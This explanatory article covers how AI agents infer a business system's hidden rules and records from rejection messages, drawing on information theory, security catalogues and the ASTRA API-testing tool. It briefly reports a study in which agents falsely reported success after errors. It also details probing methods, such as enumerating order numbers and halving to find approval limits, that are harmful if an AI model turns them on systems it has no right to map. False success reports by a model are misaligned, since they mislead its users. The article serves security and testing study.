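# How AI agents infer a business system's hidden rules and data from its error messages

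## What a rejection message reveals to an outsider

A rejection message is any answer which shows that a computer system has refused an input, such as a line of error text under a form, a numeric status code or a bounced email. It is usually meant to help the sender correct the input. But a sender who varies the input and compares the answers can also work out things that the system's owner never published, such as the fields the system expects, the rules it applies or the records it holds. Security researchers have studied this kind of inference for more than twenty years. For most of that time the sender was a person, or a script that a person had written for one system. An AI agent (a language model that acts through tools, sees the results and decides its next step) needs no such script, because it can read a refusal written for a human clerk and try again.

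### Four refused invoices

Suppose a manufacturer called Calder Pumps has its suppliers enter invoices on a web portal with fields for a supplier number, an order number and an amount. A small gasket maker gives this job to an AI agent, along with a blurred scan of Calder's order. The portal is a black-box system to the agent, which can see the portal's responses to inputs but not its code or data. Calder has set up several validation rules, which are tests an input must pass before the system accepts it. The agent does not know these rules, and the portal rejects its first four invoices.

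| Invoice | Supplier number | Order number | Amount | Portal's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4471 | 20815 | 1,240.00 | Supplier number must have six digits |
| 2 | 004471 | 20815 | 1,240.00 | Order number not found |
| 3 | 004471 | 20875 | 1,240.00 | Order belongs to another supplier |
| 4 | 004471 | 20876 | 1,240.00 | Amount exceeds open balance by more than 5% |

The agent learns from the first refusal that supplier numbers have six digits, but not whether any particular supplier exists. It then puts two zeros in front of its number, which is a guess because the message didn't mention zeros.

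The second refusal indicates that Calder's stored data contains no order 20815. The agent rereads the scan and decides that the blurred 1 is a 7. The third answer shows that order 20875 exists and that Calder placed it with another company, which the gasket maker should not have been able to learn. It also clarifies the second refusal. "Order number not found" might have meant "not found among your orders", but the portal has a separate message for other suppliers' orders, so order 20815 probably doesn't exist at all.

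The agent finds the right order number, 20876, in an old email from Calder, and the fourth invoice passes more checks than the first three before it is rejected. The agent can now infer that this order exists, that it belongs to supplier 004471 (so the zeros were right) and that Calder tolerates overcharges of up to five percent. It can also infer that the open balance is at most 1,180.95, because 1,240.00 would be within five percent of anything higher. The email shows that the order was for 1,180.00 and that the gasket maker had added 60.00 for freight, which explains the refusal. Retyping the invoice will not fix that, so the agent stops and asks the bookkeeper.

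*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) evaluated language-model agents on realistic APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. The agents tended to persist too long after an error, often to the point of distorting what the user wanted and falsely reporting success.

The portal is invented, but its checks are ordinary. Oracle's *Payables Open Interface Report*, a documentation page for software that imports invoices into a company's accounts, lists dozens of reasons for rejecting an invoice. They include an invalid order number, a supplier that does not match the one on the order, and a unit price outside the company's tolerance. Oracle wrote the report for the buying company's own staff, who are allowed to see this information anyway, so disclosure begins only when a company passes such reasons on to outsiders.

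The order in which a system runs its checks can also reveal information. According to Oracle's *Payables Open Interface Import Troubleshooting*, a problem with the invoice as a whole, such as a missing supplier or a duplicate invoice number, ends validation at once, and the software checks individual lines only if the invoice-level information is correct. A sender who knows this can infer from an error about a line that the invoice-level checks passed.

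### Structure, rules and data

The gasket maker's agent learned about the system's structure, rules and data. The structure is the fields and their formats, such as the six digits of a supplier number. The rules are limits, such as the five percent tolerance, and dependencies between fields, such as the requirement that order and supplier belong together. The data is which records exist and what they contain.

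Rejection messages about structure can reveal a lot. One of the reasons in Oracle's list states that a line type may be item, freight, tax or miscellaneous, so a single wrong entry reveals all the permitted values.

More often, an outsider has to piece the rules together, and a refusal that stays the same can be as useful for this as one that changes. The software company SAP describes a case in which its cloud product refuses a new invoice as a duplicate of a cancelled one, even though the amounts differ, because the duplicate check does not compare amounts by default. A sender who changed only the amount and got the same refusal could infer this without seeing SAP's explanation.

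The same SAP article mentions another message that may appear next to the duplicate error. It reports a temporary lock and names a user and the purchase order that user is processing. This is helpful to a colleague, but a supplier who saw it would learn two pieces of data, the identity of an employee and the existence of a live order.

A rejection message can still be misleading. NC eProcurement, North Carolina's state purchasing service, tells users that the error "The supplier isn't valid" appears when the supplier's record has an end date. An outsider would reasonably conclude that the supplier doesn't exist, when its record exists but has expired.

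### Format rules and record-dependent checks

How sensitive a rejection message is depends largely on what information the system used to reject the input. A format rule is a validation rule that depends only on the input, such as "the date must have eight digits". A record-dependent check compares the input with stored data, as in "this order number exists". Format rules here also include arithmetic checks that need only the invoice, such as whether quantity times unit price equals the line amount.

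The electronic filing system of the US tax authority uses both, and the IRS's *Modernized e-File (MeF) Guide for Software Developers and Transmitters* (2025) sets out the sequence. The system first tests each tax return against schemas, which are published files that define field lengths, data types and allowed values. A return that fails goes no further. A return that passes then meets the "business rules", and these are a mixture. Some need only the return itself:

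- The total assets on one line of a corporate return must equal the total on another.
- A phone number must not consist entirely of zeros.
- A bank routing number must satisfy the banking industry's algorithm for such numbers, which a made-up number can do without belonging to any bank.

Other checks require the authority's records. The system rejects a return that it has already received and accepted, or one whose electronic filing number is not listed as accepted in its database.

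The IRS recommends that filers check their returns against its schemas on their own machines before filing. It can share the schemas because they contain no taxpayer data, but filers cannot run the database checks themselves. Thomson Reuters, which provides tax software, warns that if a taxpayer's identification number does not match the first four characters of the name on file, the mismatch will be found only after the return reaches the IRS. *Test business logic data validation (OTG-BUSLOGIC-001)*, from the security foundation OWASP, makes the same distinction for people who test web applications. Testers can often check simple boundaries at the point of entry, whereas business logic validation "usually requires checking some other system".

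An owner could therefore print every format rule in a manual, and the sender would then learn nothing new from a refusal under one of those rules. But the owner can't publish the answers to record-dependent checks in advance without publishing the records. Each of those answers, whether an acceptance or a refusal, reveals some fact about stored data. The sender is often entitled to that fact, as when the gasket maker learns that its own order exists, but the gasket maker has no comparable claim to know about order 20875.

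Some rejection messages reveal both a rule and data. Calder's fourth refusal disclosed the five percent tolerance, a rule Calder could have published without harm, but also an upper limit on a balance in Calder's books.

### What counts as an answer, and what makes a system an oracle

Besides the error text, a sender can learn from a reply's status code, length and timing. Web servers attach a three-digit status code to each reply, such as 404 for "not found", and programs often check it before any text. Two replies with identical wording may differ in length because of markup that isn't displayed. A system that searches its orders before refusing a request may take slightly longer to reply than one that stops at a missing digit.

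Some answers arrive later and by another route. When a mail server cannot deliver an email, it sends a notice called a bounce, usually with a code and a reason. The IRS issues a receipt when a tax return comes in and makes its decision available later in an acknowledgement file, with a rule number, an error message and, where appropriate, the value that caused the problem. Other systems return what looks like success although they did not carry out the request as meant (a silent failure), and some return nothing.

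A system is an oracle when such answers let an outsider test guesses about something hidden. The term comes from cryptography, not the software company. Vaudenay's 2002 paper *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* looked at encryption schemes that fill up the last block of a message with padding, which the receiver checks after decrypting. If the receiver's reaction shows whether the padding was valid, an outsider can send a series of forged messages and use the reactions to recover the original text without the key, with an average of 1,024 queries per eight-byte block. Vaudenay credited Bleichenbacher with a similar attack model against an earlier target.

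Vaudenay's paper also considers receivers that send no error message. Under IPSEC, a set of standards for protecting internet traffic, a receiver discards a badly padded message and logs the error. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an outsider could get one bit of information from the lack of a reply, so the attack might still apply.

Calder's portal is an oracle for a more mundane question. Its reply to an order number shows whether Calder has that order. This involves no encryption and no fault in the portal's code.

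### The names in security catalogues

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed catalogue that the US nonprofit MITRE publishes, has several numbered entries for this weakness, divided by where the information is located.

MITRE's *CWE-209* covers error messages that themselves contain sensitive information about a system's environment, users or data. Its examples include messages that print the full path of a configuration file or a failed database query. SAP's message that names a user and an order would fall into this category if an outsider could see it.

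MITRE's *CWE-203*, "Observable Discrepancy", covers leaks through differences in behaviour that an outsider can observe, such as in replies or timing, even when no sensitive words are revealed. The narrower *CWE-204* covers differences between responses. Its standard example is a login page that returns "unknown username" in one case and "incorrect password" in the other. Neither phrase is secret, but anyone who sees the second has found a valid username. The entry's list of real cases includes account number enumeration, in which someone tests many numbers to find out which ones exist.

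MITRE recommends that the login page use one generic rejection message, "incorrect username or password", for several different causes. But an outsider can still sometimes work out the cause when the wording is identical. CWE-203 includes the case of an encryption product that skipped one of its calculations when the padding was wrong, so the time it took revealed what had failed. MITRE records this under the name "Vaudenay timing attack".

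The definitions of CWE-203 and CWE-204 both refer to an unauthorised actor, so whether a message is a weakness depends on who receives it. Calder's fourth refusal gave a supplier useful information about its own order. The difference between the second refusal ("not found") and the third ("belongs to another supplier") is a clear instance of CWE-204, because it lets any supplier find out which of Calder's order numbers are in use.

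### What probing is and is not

Probing means sending inputs to a system to learn about it from its answers. MITRE's *CAPEC-54*, an entry in a companion catalogue of attack patterns, breaks probing into steps. The sender finds out which parameters a user can control, puts something into each that causes an error, changes the content based on that error, and repeats this until the replies add up to a map of the application. The entry rates sending the inputs as easy, but interpreting the errors as a skilled task that requires detailed knowledge of the platform and of software design. Since the entry's last listed change, in September 2022, interpreting error text has become routine for language models.

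Someone guessing a password wants to get in and gains little from wrong guesses, while someone probing a system learns from the refusals. Probing can also make password guessing easier. MITRE points out that a login page that confirms usernames makes it easier to obtain half of the necessary credentials.

Probing a system differs from exploiting a software flaw, which means making the system do something its builders did not intend. A system can work exactly as designed while someone probes it, and Calder's portal was right to refuse all four invoices. MITRE accordingly puts the follow-up attack in a separate, later phase. It is not entirely consistent, though, because it also gives blind SQL injection as an example of the pattern. In that technique, an attacker enters database commands in an input field and reads their effects from the replies, so the probing itself exploits a flaw.

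Correcting an honest mistake is much harder to tell apart from probing. The gasket maker's agent changed one field after each refusal, based on the error, which is very nearly what CAPEC-54 describes. The difference is where each new value came from. The agent took 20875 from a second look at the scan and 20876 from an email. If it had gone on to try 20877 and 20878 with no document behind them, it would have been enumerating Calder's orders, even if its only aim was to get one genuine invoice accepted. Calder would have trouble seeing the difference, because a confused bookkeeper also causes repeated errors from the same piece of code, which MITRE lists as the sign of probing.

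## How much can be learned from each rejected attempt

Calder's portal gave the gasket maker's agent a different answer to each of its first four invoices, and the agent learned something new each time. If the portal had answered only "rejected", the agent would still have learned something from each attempt, but less. How much less can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and depends only on how many possibilities the sender starts with and how many different answers the system can give. The calculation is therefore the same for a person, a script or an AI agent.

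### The fewest attempts that can suffice

Suppose that one of n possibilities is true and that the system has k distinguishable answers. Any attempt then sorts the possibilities into at most k groups, one for each answer, and the reply shows the sender which group contains the truth. If the sender is unlucky, it is the largest group, which holds at least n/k of the possibilities. A second attempt can leave n/k² of them, and t attempts can leave n/kᵗ. The sender is finished when a single possibility remains, so kᵗ has to be at least as large as n. The worst case therefore takes at least

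log n / log k

attempts, rounded up. With only two answers, "accepted" and "rejected", this is the base-2 logarithm of n. Each answer is then worth at most one bit, the amount of information that cuts the possibilities in half. Two identically worded refusals count as different answers if their timing gives them away.

No sender can beat this bound in the worst case, but a sender may need far more attempts than the bound. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) calculates the bound for a word game in which the player guesses a hidden eight-letter word and gets one of three marks for each letter, so each guess has 3⁸, or 6,561, possible responses. The dictionary has only about 5,000 words, so the bound is one attempt, but the actual worst case is two or three.

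### Finding an approval limit by halving

Suppose Calder's portal accepts invoices up to a limit and rejects anything larger. The limit is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 10,000, and the gasket maker doesn't know it. Its order is big enough that the open balance never causes a rejection, and the portal returns only "accepted" or "rejected".

The agent could start by billing 5,001 dollars. If the portal accepts, the limit is between 5,001 and 10,000, and if it rejects, the limit is between 1 and 5,000. Either way, 5,000 candidates remain. If the agent keeps splitting the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, it finds the limit in at most 14 attempts. No method can guarantee fewer, because 13 accept-or-reject answers can distinguish at most 2¹³, or 8,192, of the 10,000 candidates. *Game of Thought* (2026), which treats the game of twenty questions as a contest against an opponent,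 finds that splitting the candidates evenly with each yes/no question minimises the number of questions in the worst case.

A wider range would barely make the limit harder to find. If the limit could be anything up to a million dollars, the agent would need at most 20 attempts. An error message such as "amount over limit" wouldn't help the agent much either, since it changed only the amount.

### Three codes with a hundred values each

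Suppose that the portal also requires a cost centre, a project code and a buyer code, each a two-digit number from 00 to 99, and that the gasket maker knows none of them. Only one of the million possible combinations is right. The time it takes to find that combination depends on how the portal reports errors.

If the portal reports every wrong field at once, the agent can work on all three together. It enters 00 in each field, then 01, and so on, and keeps any value the portal doesn't report as wrong. The whole invoice is correct within 100 attempts, because each field has only 100 possible values.

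If the portal reports only the first wrong field, the agent has to correct the fields one at a time. The portal may refuse the invoice 99 times for each field before accepting it, for a total of 298 attempts including the accepted one.

If the portal returns the same message for every error, such as "invalid coding", the agent can't tell when it has one or two codes right. Each rejected attempt rules out only one combination, so the search can take a million attempts.

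| What the portal reports | Distinguishable answers | Lower bound | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrong field | 8 | 7 | 100 |
| The first wrong field | 4 | 10 | 298 |
| "Invalid coding" for any error | 2 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

The bound is much too optimistic here, especially in the last row. Attempts to find the approval limit also had only two possible responses, yet the agent found it in 14 attempts. An amount is either too high or low enough, so testing one in the middle of the remaining range rules out half the candidates, whereas a wrong code rules out only itself.

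*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves that no strategy avoids this. In the proof, an opponent who hasn't yet settled on a secret answers "no" as long as more than one candidate is left. Each "no" removes at most one candidate, so a sender looking for one item among N may need N − 1 questions. For Calder's codes, that is 999,999 refusals, plus one attempt to submit the remaining combination. People who guess payment-card details benefit from the same gap when a website lets them test one detail at a time.

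### What a generic message can hide

The message "Invalid coding" protects the three codes well, but an equally uninformative "rejected" does almost nothing to protect the approval limit. A generic message hides which rule failed, but it cannot hide a rule whose effect shows in the outcome. Bultan's lecture slides *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (2021) give the example of a password checker with no side channels, meaning that an outsider learns nothing from its timing or other behaviour. The checker still leaks information because its normal output shows whether the guess was right. That leak is tiny for a good password, but for an approval limit it is a full bit out of about 13.

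The codes also protect much less once the sender has one accepted invoice. Suppose Calder prints the correct codes on its orders. The gasket maker can then copy an accepted invoice and change only the amount, apart from the routine new invoice number. If the portal refuses it, the amount must be the reason, however vague the message. So a generic message hides much more from a stranger than from an established supplier, who has accepted invoices to start from.

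Calder could answer "received" to everything and decide later. This would slow the questioning but not stop it, because the supplier would still learn the decision when the money arrived or failed to arrive. A limit on how many inputs a sender may try would easily block a search through a million codes, but a limit low enough to block 14 invoices might also block a busy supplier.

### Learning from queries

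A limit or a code is a single hidden value, but validation rules can be more complicated. The standard theory of how to learn them comes from Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). In this theory, a learner tries to discover a hidden rule by asking a teacher two kinds of question about it.

In a membership query, the learner presents one case and asks whether the rule allows it. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess at the rule and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a case on which the guess and the real rule disagree. Angluin's 1988 paper explains the difference with poker, where the hidden rule determines which hands beat which. In a membership query, the learner shows two hands and asks whether the first beats the second. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that a hand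 wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher could refute this with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

Angluin's L* algorithm uses both kinds of query. It fills a table with answers to membership queries until the table describes one consistent candidate rule, then tests that candidate with an equivalence query. It adds any counterexample to the table and repeats the cycle. L* works for rules that a machine with a finite number of internal states can check by reading the input one symbol at a time, which include many format rules. The time it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

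A business system normally answers only membership queries. Sending an invoice is a membership query, and *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) notes that running the system is usually enough to answer one. For an equivalence query, the agent would have to submit a whole theory, such as "Calder accepts any invoice up to 8,000 dollars that is within five percent of the open balance", and get back either a confirmation or an invoice that contradicts it. Portals have no field for this, but a clerk in Calder's accounts department might answer it by phone, which is one reason asking a person can save so many attempts.

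The usual substitute is to test the theory on many random cases. In Angluin's version, a learner needs 74 cases to check its first theory, and slightly more for each later one, to be 95 percent sure that the theory is wrong on no more than five percent of cases. The guarantee applies only to cases drawn from the same source as the tests. If Calder has a special rule for invoices in a foreign currency and the gasket maker always bills in dollars, no number of ordinary invoices will reveal that rule. The learner may need very many tests to be confident about rare cases too. *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]* (2021) notes that an adequate approximation can take a number of membership queries that grows exponentially with the number of states in the system.

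Error messages that show where an input failed make up for some of this. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, studied parsers that read an input from left to right and stop as soon as no continuation could make it valid. In a date that starts with a two-digit day, for example, the first digit can't be 4. A parser that stops there rules out every string that starts with 4, while a plain "invalid" would rule out only the string submitted. A portal that reports the first wrong field gives similar information.

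The three researchers built this extra answer into a version of L* and proved that it always saves queries if the rule rejects some beginnings no matter what follows, as most practical formats do. With the 256-symbol alphabet in their experiments, the guaranteed saving is at least 256 queries. The saving was larger in tests on dates, arithmetic expressions, nested brackets and the data format JSON.

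Fernando and colleagues also tried replacing the algorithm's equivalence queries with random strings. The learned rules for arithmetic and JSON then scored zero on a scale from 0 to 1, because almost no random string is valid and the algorithm had hardly any accepted inputs to learn from. When they instead built test strings by extending beginnings that the parser had not yet rejected, the best scores were at or close to 1. So the position of an error can be enough to learn a format without a single valid example.

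### Measuring the leak

The worst-case number of attempts is a crude measure of what a sender has learned after, say, five attempts. Köpf and Basin developed a finer measure in *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007) for hardware that leaks cryptographic keys through timing or power use. They later applied the method to a security protocol (Köpf and Basin, 2011), and it fits a supplier portal just as well.

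In this model, the possible secrets can be grouped by the answer they would produce for a given input. The sender picks an input, learns from the answer which group contains the secret, and uses that to pick the next input. A full strategy is a tree, with an input at each branching point and the secrets that are still possible at the end of each branch.

Köpf and Basin's small example has four possible secrets and three possible inputs. One input separates 1 from 2, 3 and 4, another separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and the third separates 1, 2 and 3 from 4. The approval limit example has the same structure if the limit is one, two, three or four dollars. A sender who starts with the even split always finds the secret in two steps, but one who starts by separating 1 from the rest may need three.

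Shannon entropy measures how much is left to learn. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible secrets, where p is the probability of each. If all n secrets are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n bits. The leak after a given number of attempts is the starting entropy minus the average entropy that remains if the sender has used the best possible strategy.

An agent starts with 13.3 bits of uncertainty about Calder's approval limit, and the first well-chosen invoice removes one bit. It starts with 19.9 bits of uncertainty about the three codes. The first attempt at the codes removes 0.24 bits on average if the portal reports every wrong field, 0.08 if it reports only the first wrong field, and about 0.00002 if it gives the same error message whichever fields are wrong.

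Entropy is an average, and an owner may care more about the chance that a sender succeeds early. Köpf and Basin therefore also calculate the average number of guesses a sender needs to find the secret, and the number needed for a chosen chance of success. With one message for all errors, a sender needs about 500,000 guesses on average to find Calder's codes, but only 10,000 for a one percent chance of finding them.

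The entropy is also lower if some values of the secret are more likely than others. Companies often choose round numbers, and an agent that suspects a limit of 5,000 dollars can confirm it with two invoices, one for 5,000 and one for 5,001. Language models can draw on a lot of information about how businesses usually set such limits, so their uncertainty may start well below 13.3 bits.

However, the measure assumes a perfect sender, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how the system turns inputs into answers, which an outsider facing Calder's portal doesn't have. Real agents also waste some of their attempts. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) had language models ask yes/no questions about hidden ships in the game Battleship and calculated the expected information from each question in bits. It found that 14.6 percent of GPT-4o's questions and 18.5 percent of Llama-4-Scout's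 could not reveal anything new. A simple statistical procedure for choosing among possible questions almost eliminated these and raised the average expected information per question to 94.2 percent of the theoretical maximum.

Agents can also fail to use the answers they get. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to work out hidden programs, symbol patterns and equations from examples of inputs and outputs. On the programs and patterns, GPT-4o's prior knowledge probably gave it an early lead over a Bayesian algorithm, which weighs every candidate rule by how well it fits the evidence. But GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples, while the algorithm kept improving up to 100.

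GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own inputs. A fresh copy of the model that received the same inputs and outputs as ready-made examples did worse, so the choice of informative inputs doesn't fully explain the improvement. Geng and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit came from the model testing and revising its own hypotheses. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones may come considerably closer to the ideal.

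### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the hidden rule stays the same, which a halving search never checks. Suppose Calder's limit is 6,000 dollars when the portal accepts the agent's first invoice for 5,001, and Calder then lowers it to 3,000. The portal refuses every later invoice, because they are all for more than 5,001, and the agent concludes that the limit is exactly 5,001, even though each answer was correct when the portal gave it. The agent could discover the problem by sending another invoice for 5,001, which would take one more attempt. Checks that depend on records are especially unstable, and the sender may change the data itself, because every invoice that Calder accepts lowers the open balance that the next one has to fit.

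Answers can also be partly random, for instance when an overloaded server rejects some valid requests or clerks apply a rule inconsistently. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) shows that if each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the number of attempts grows from log₂ n to roughly log₂ n / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) is the entropy of a single right-or-wrong outcome. If one answer in ten is wrong, finding the approval limit takes about 25 attempts instead of 14, plus a margin that depends on how sure the sender wants to be.

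That result requires tracking how likely each candidate is. An agent might use a simpler method and send each invoice several times, then go with the majority response. The formula in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) calls for 36 copies of each of the 14 invoices, 504 in all, to guarantee a 95 percent chance of getting the limit right.

Neither approach works if the errors are not independent. A clerk who has misunderstood a rule will give the same wrong answer 36 times. A portal that checks for duplicates, as SAP's and the tax authority's systems do, will refuse the second copy because it is a duplicate, regardless of the amount.

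Rules that interact are a more serious obstacle. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test of how well agents explore changing environments, includes several ways in which rules can combine:

- Every input has to clear its own threshold.
- One input above its threshold is enough.
- The system adds the inputs up with different weights.
- The inputs have an order of priority, and the first one to clear its threshold decides the result.

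Changing one field at a time can mislead an agent in each of these cases. If Calder accepts either a valid order number or a manager's approval, an agent that already has the approval can change the order number freely and will conclude that the portal doesn't check it.

Suppose acceptance depends on d yes/no conditions and the agent knows nothing about how they combine. There are then 2 to the power of 2ᵈ possible rules, so by the bound, an agent that is told only "accepted" or "rejected" needs 2ᵈ attempts, one for every combination. Five conditions take 32 attempts, and 20 take more than a million. People write business rules for other people to follow, so an agent that assumes a simple form will usually need far fewer attempts. But it may settle on a simple rule that fits every answer so far and is still wrong.

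Finally, the arithmetic assumes that an attempt has no consequences, but Calder intends to pay every invoice the portal accepts. If the approval limit is $10,000, the portal accepts all 14 of the agent's invoices, and the gasket maker has billed Calder about $130,000 for gaskets it may never have delivered.

A sender who wants to avoid this needs many more attempts. If it can allow only one accepted invoice, it has to start at 10,000 dollars and come down one dollar at a time, which may take 9,999 attempts. If it can allow two, it can come down in larger steps until the first acceptance, then return to the last rejected amount and come down from there one dollar at a time, which takes at most 141 attempts. If it can't allow any, it can learn only that the limit is lower than the smallest amount it has tried.

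## How AI agents work out validation rules from error messages

Calder could remove that obstacle by giving its suppliers a test copy of the portal. The copy would apply the same rules as the real portal, but Calder would never pay the invoices it accepted, and the copy would delete each invoice after answering so that the open balance stayed the same. The gasket maker's agent could then send test invoices without causing problems if they were accepted, and it could work out a rule in a simple loop. It would send an input, read the answer, form a candidate rule that would explain the answer, and choose the next input to test that rule.

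### Finding a freight rule in six invoices

The gasket maker still wants to charge 60 dollars for freight. Calder has added fields to the portal for freight and a carrier reference, the number a shipping company assigns to a delivery. The agent bills the gaskets at 1,180.00, the amount on the order, and varies only the two new fields.

| Invoice | Freight | Carrier reference | Agent's prediction | Portal's answer |
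|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.00 | Blank | None | Carrier reference required |
| 2 | 0.00 | Blank | Accepted | Accepted |
| 3 | 20.00 | Blank | Refused | Accepted |
| 4 | 50.00 | Blank | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5 | 50.01 | Blank | Refused | Carrier reference required |
| 6 | 60.00 | 88213 | Accepted | Accepted |

The agent leaves the carrier reference blank at first because it doesn't know whether Calder needs one. Starting with as few fields as possible makes the portal's responses easier to interpret. If the agent had filled in both fields and the portal had accepted the invoice, the agent wouldn't have learned that the reference was required.

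The first error message names the missing field but doesn't show when the portal requires it. Calder might require a reference on every invoice, on every invoice with freight, or only for large freight charges. The agent removes only the freight charge, and the portal accepts the second invoice, so Calder doesn't require a reference on every invoice. If the agent had also changed the amount for the gaskets, it couldn't have told which change got the invoice accepted.

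The agent now has a candidate rule, that any freight charge needs a carrier reference. Adding a reference would get its invoice accepted but wouldn't reveal that the rule is wrong. The agent therefore tries a case that should fail under the rule, a 20-dollar charge with no reference. The portal accepts it, so small charges must be exempt, and the cut-off is at least 20 dollars and less than 60. The agent guesses a round number, 50, rather than halving that range, and confirms it with invoices for 50.00 and 50.01. The last invoice checks that a 60-dollar charge is accepted with a reference.

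If an agent's candidate rule is too strict, it forbids some invoices that the portal would accept, and the agent can discover this only by sending an invoice it expects the portal to refuse. If the rule is too lax, it allows some invoices that the portal would refuse, and the agent can discover this only by sending one it expects the portal to accept. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) explain this in *FALSIFYBENCH*, drawing on a 1987 paper by the psychologists Klayman and Ha. A rule can also be too strict for some invoices and too lax for others, in which case either kind of test can reveal the error.

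The agent then records what it has learned, so that it doesn't have to repeat the six invoices next month. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this with business software. Each note must contain one concise claim, a confidence level and a short description of where the claim applies. The agent compares the new note with its old ones, and narrows, corrects or deletes any that the new evidence contradicts. The procedure also includes a warning that a successful task doesn't confirm every assumption the agent made. For example, Calder's portal accepted a five-digit carrier reference, but that doesn't show that references must have five digits.

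Such notes can save agents a lot of work. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), agents kept a folder of notes while they worked through a series of tasks on three business platforms, and their success rate rose on all three. On ServiceNow, which companies use to manage internal requests, the average cost per task fell by 43.7 percent, to 44 cents, largely because the agents didn't have to explore the same API again. The ServiceNow folder grew quickly over the first third of the tasks and then levelled off.

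The gasket maker's agent stops after six invoices because it can now bill its freight and doesn't need the special rules for orders it never gets.

### What a language model adds to automatic testing

Software testers automated parts of this loop long before language models could help. Their tools start from an API's specification, a machine-readable list of its operations and the fields each one takes. Some also react to the API's replies. MOREST, from 2022, uses status codes to decide the order of its calls. ARAT-RL, from 2023, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and bases the rewards on status codes. But Sondhi, Sharma and Saha (2025) point out in *Utilizing API Response for Test Refinement* that ARAT-RL doesn't use the error messages. After Calder's first refusal, it would detect that the invoice was invalid but not that a carrier reference was missing.

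Researchers first used language models to read specifications. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve REST API Testing* (2023) presented RESTGPT, a tool that extracts rules and example values from the human-readable descriptions in a specification. This helps only with rules that somebody wrote down, and Sondhi, Sharma and Saha found that specifications are often incomplete or out of date.

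Error messages can be hard for a program to interpret because people write them for other people. Searching for exact field names would fail for two messages in the same 2025 paper. One states that storage capacity cannot be less than zero, but the field is called "storageCap". The other states that an email address is already in use, and the tool has to pick "emailId" from eleven fields that also include "username", "address" and "website".

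Language models can also fall back on conventions, as the gasket maker's agent did when it guessed 50 dollars. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) measured a simple version of this skill on undocumented functions in PDF readers. A language model used parameters' names to correct an older tool's guesses about what type of value each parameter takes, and got 82 of 87 right. It went wrong where a name strongly suggested a yes/no value but the function required text. An agent that relies on conventions will make the same kind of mistake with any company that doesn't follow them.

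Conventions also help little with rules that exist only inside one company. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) argues that when an error message is vague, an agent guesses from its training data, which cannot contain such a rule. The gasket maker's agent could guess a round cut-off, but it had no reason to suspect Calder wanted carrier references until the portal named the field.

Finally, an agent can carry a rule from one form to another. If a second customer's portal has the same two fields, the agent can enter a carrier reference on the first attempt. The rule is only a guess there, because the second customer may have a different cut-off or none, but it is a better starting point than leaving the field blank.

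### ASTRA, a testing tool that reads error messages

The best-documented use of this loop is software testing, where testers run the API themselves or have permission to test it. Sondhi and colleagues built a tool called ASTRA that turns error messages into rules and uses those rules to write valid requests. Testers need valid requests because an API that rejects a request during validation never runs the code that would process it.

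They first collected 17,887 error responses from 17 APIs and from an earlier study. Only 1,663 of these were different from one another. They sorted them into 14 categories, ten of which yield a rule that ASTRA can use. Some of the rules concern a single field, such as a minimum value or a list of permitted values. The more interesting ones connect several fields, and the standard specification format has no way to express them:

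- The request must contain exactly one of two fields, such as a city or a postcode.
- It must contain all of a group of fields or none of them, such as the parts of an address.
- One field requires another, as a longitude requires a latitude.
- The value of one field determines which other fields the request may or must contain.

Calder's freight rule belongs in the last of these categories, because a freight value above 50 makes the carrier reference compulsory.

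ASTRA starts by sending requests based on the specification and logging every distinct error. A language model, Mistral Large 2, assigns each error to a category. If it can't, a smaller model takes over. Sondhi and colleagues trained this smaller model on error messages they had collected, and it correctly classified 95.5 percent of the messages held out from training. An agent, also running on a Mistral model, then works out which fields the message is about and adds a formal rule to ASTRA's copy of the specification.

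The next round of requests has to obey all the rules inferred so far. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, chooses which fields to include. Another language model suggests realistic values, and the solver checks them and replaces any that break a rule. ASTRA repeats the cycle until a round produces no new errors.

ASTRA corrected its request to LanguageTool, a grammar-checking service, one error at a time. The first request included both a "text" field and a "data" field, and the API returned an error stating that exactly one of them was required. ASTRA removed one, but the second request failed because the language it had entered was not supported. That error message listed the supported languages, so ASTRA chose "en" for English, and the third request succeeded.

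Checks that depend on existing records need a different approach. When ASTRA tried to delete an order from Petstore, a demonstration API for an imaginary pet shop, the API returned an error saying the order couldn't be found. ASTRA inferred that another operation had to come first. It placed an order, took the order's number from the reply and deleted that order, so it never had to guess an order number. The gasket maker's agent can't do this, because only Calder can create Calder's orders.

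Across all the APIs the researchers tested, 22 percent of requests got a reply with no message. ASTRA then has only the status code. If the code is 404 and the request contained an identifier, ASTRA assumes a record is missing. Otherwise, it assumes a value was wrong. It usually judges success by the status code too, so it could miss a failure that returns a success code.

### How well ASTRA worked

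Sondhi and colleagues tested ASTRA on 11 public APIs with between 2 and 23 operations each. They compared it with MOREST, ARAT-RL and EvoMaster, which tests mostly at random without access to an API's code. Those three tools each had 30 minutes per API, while ASTRA needed five minutes on average and never more than 16. ASTRA sent 925 requests in total, MOREST 188,676 and ARAT-RL 429,204.

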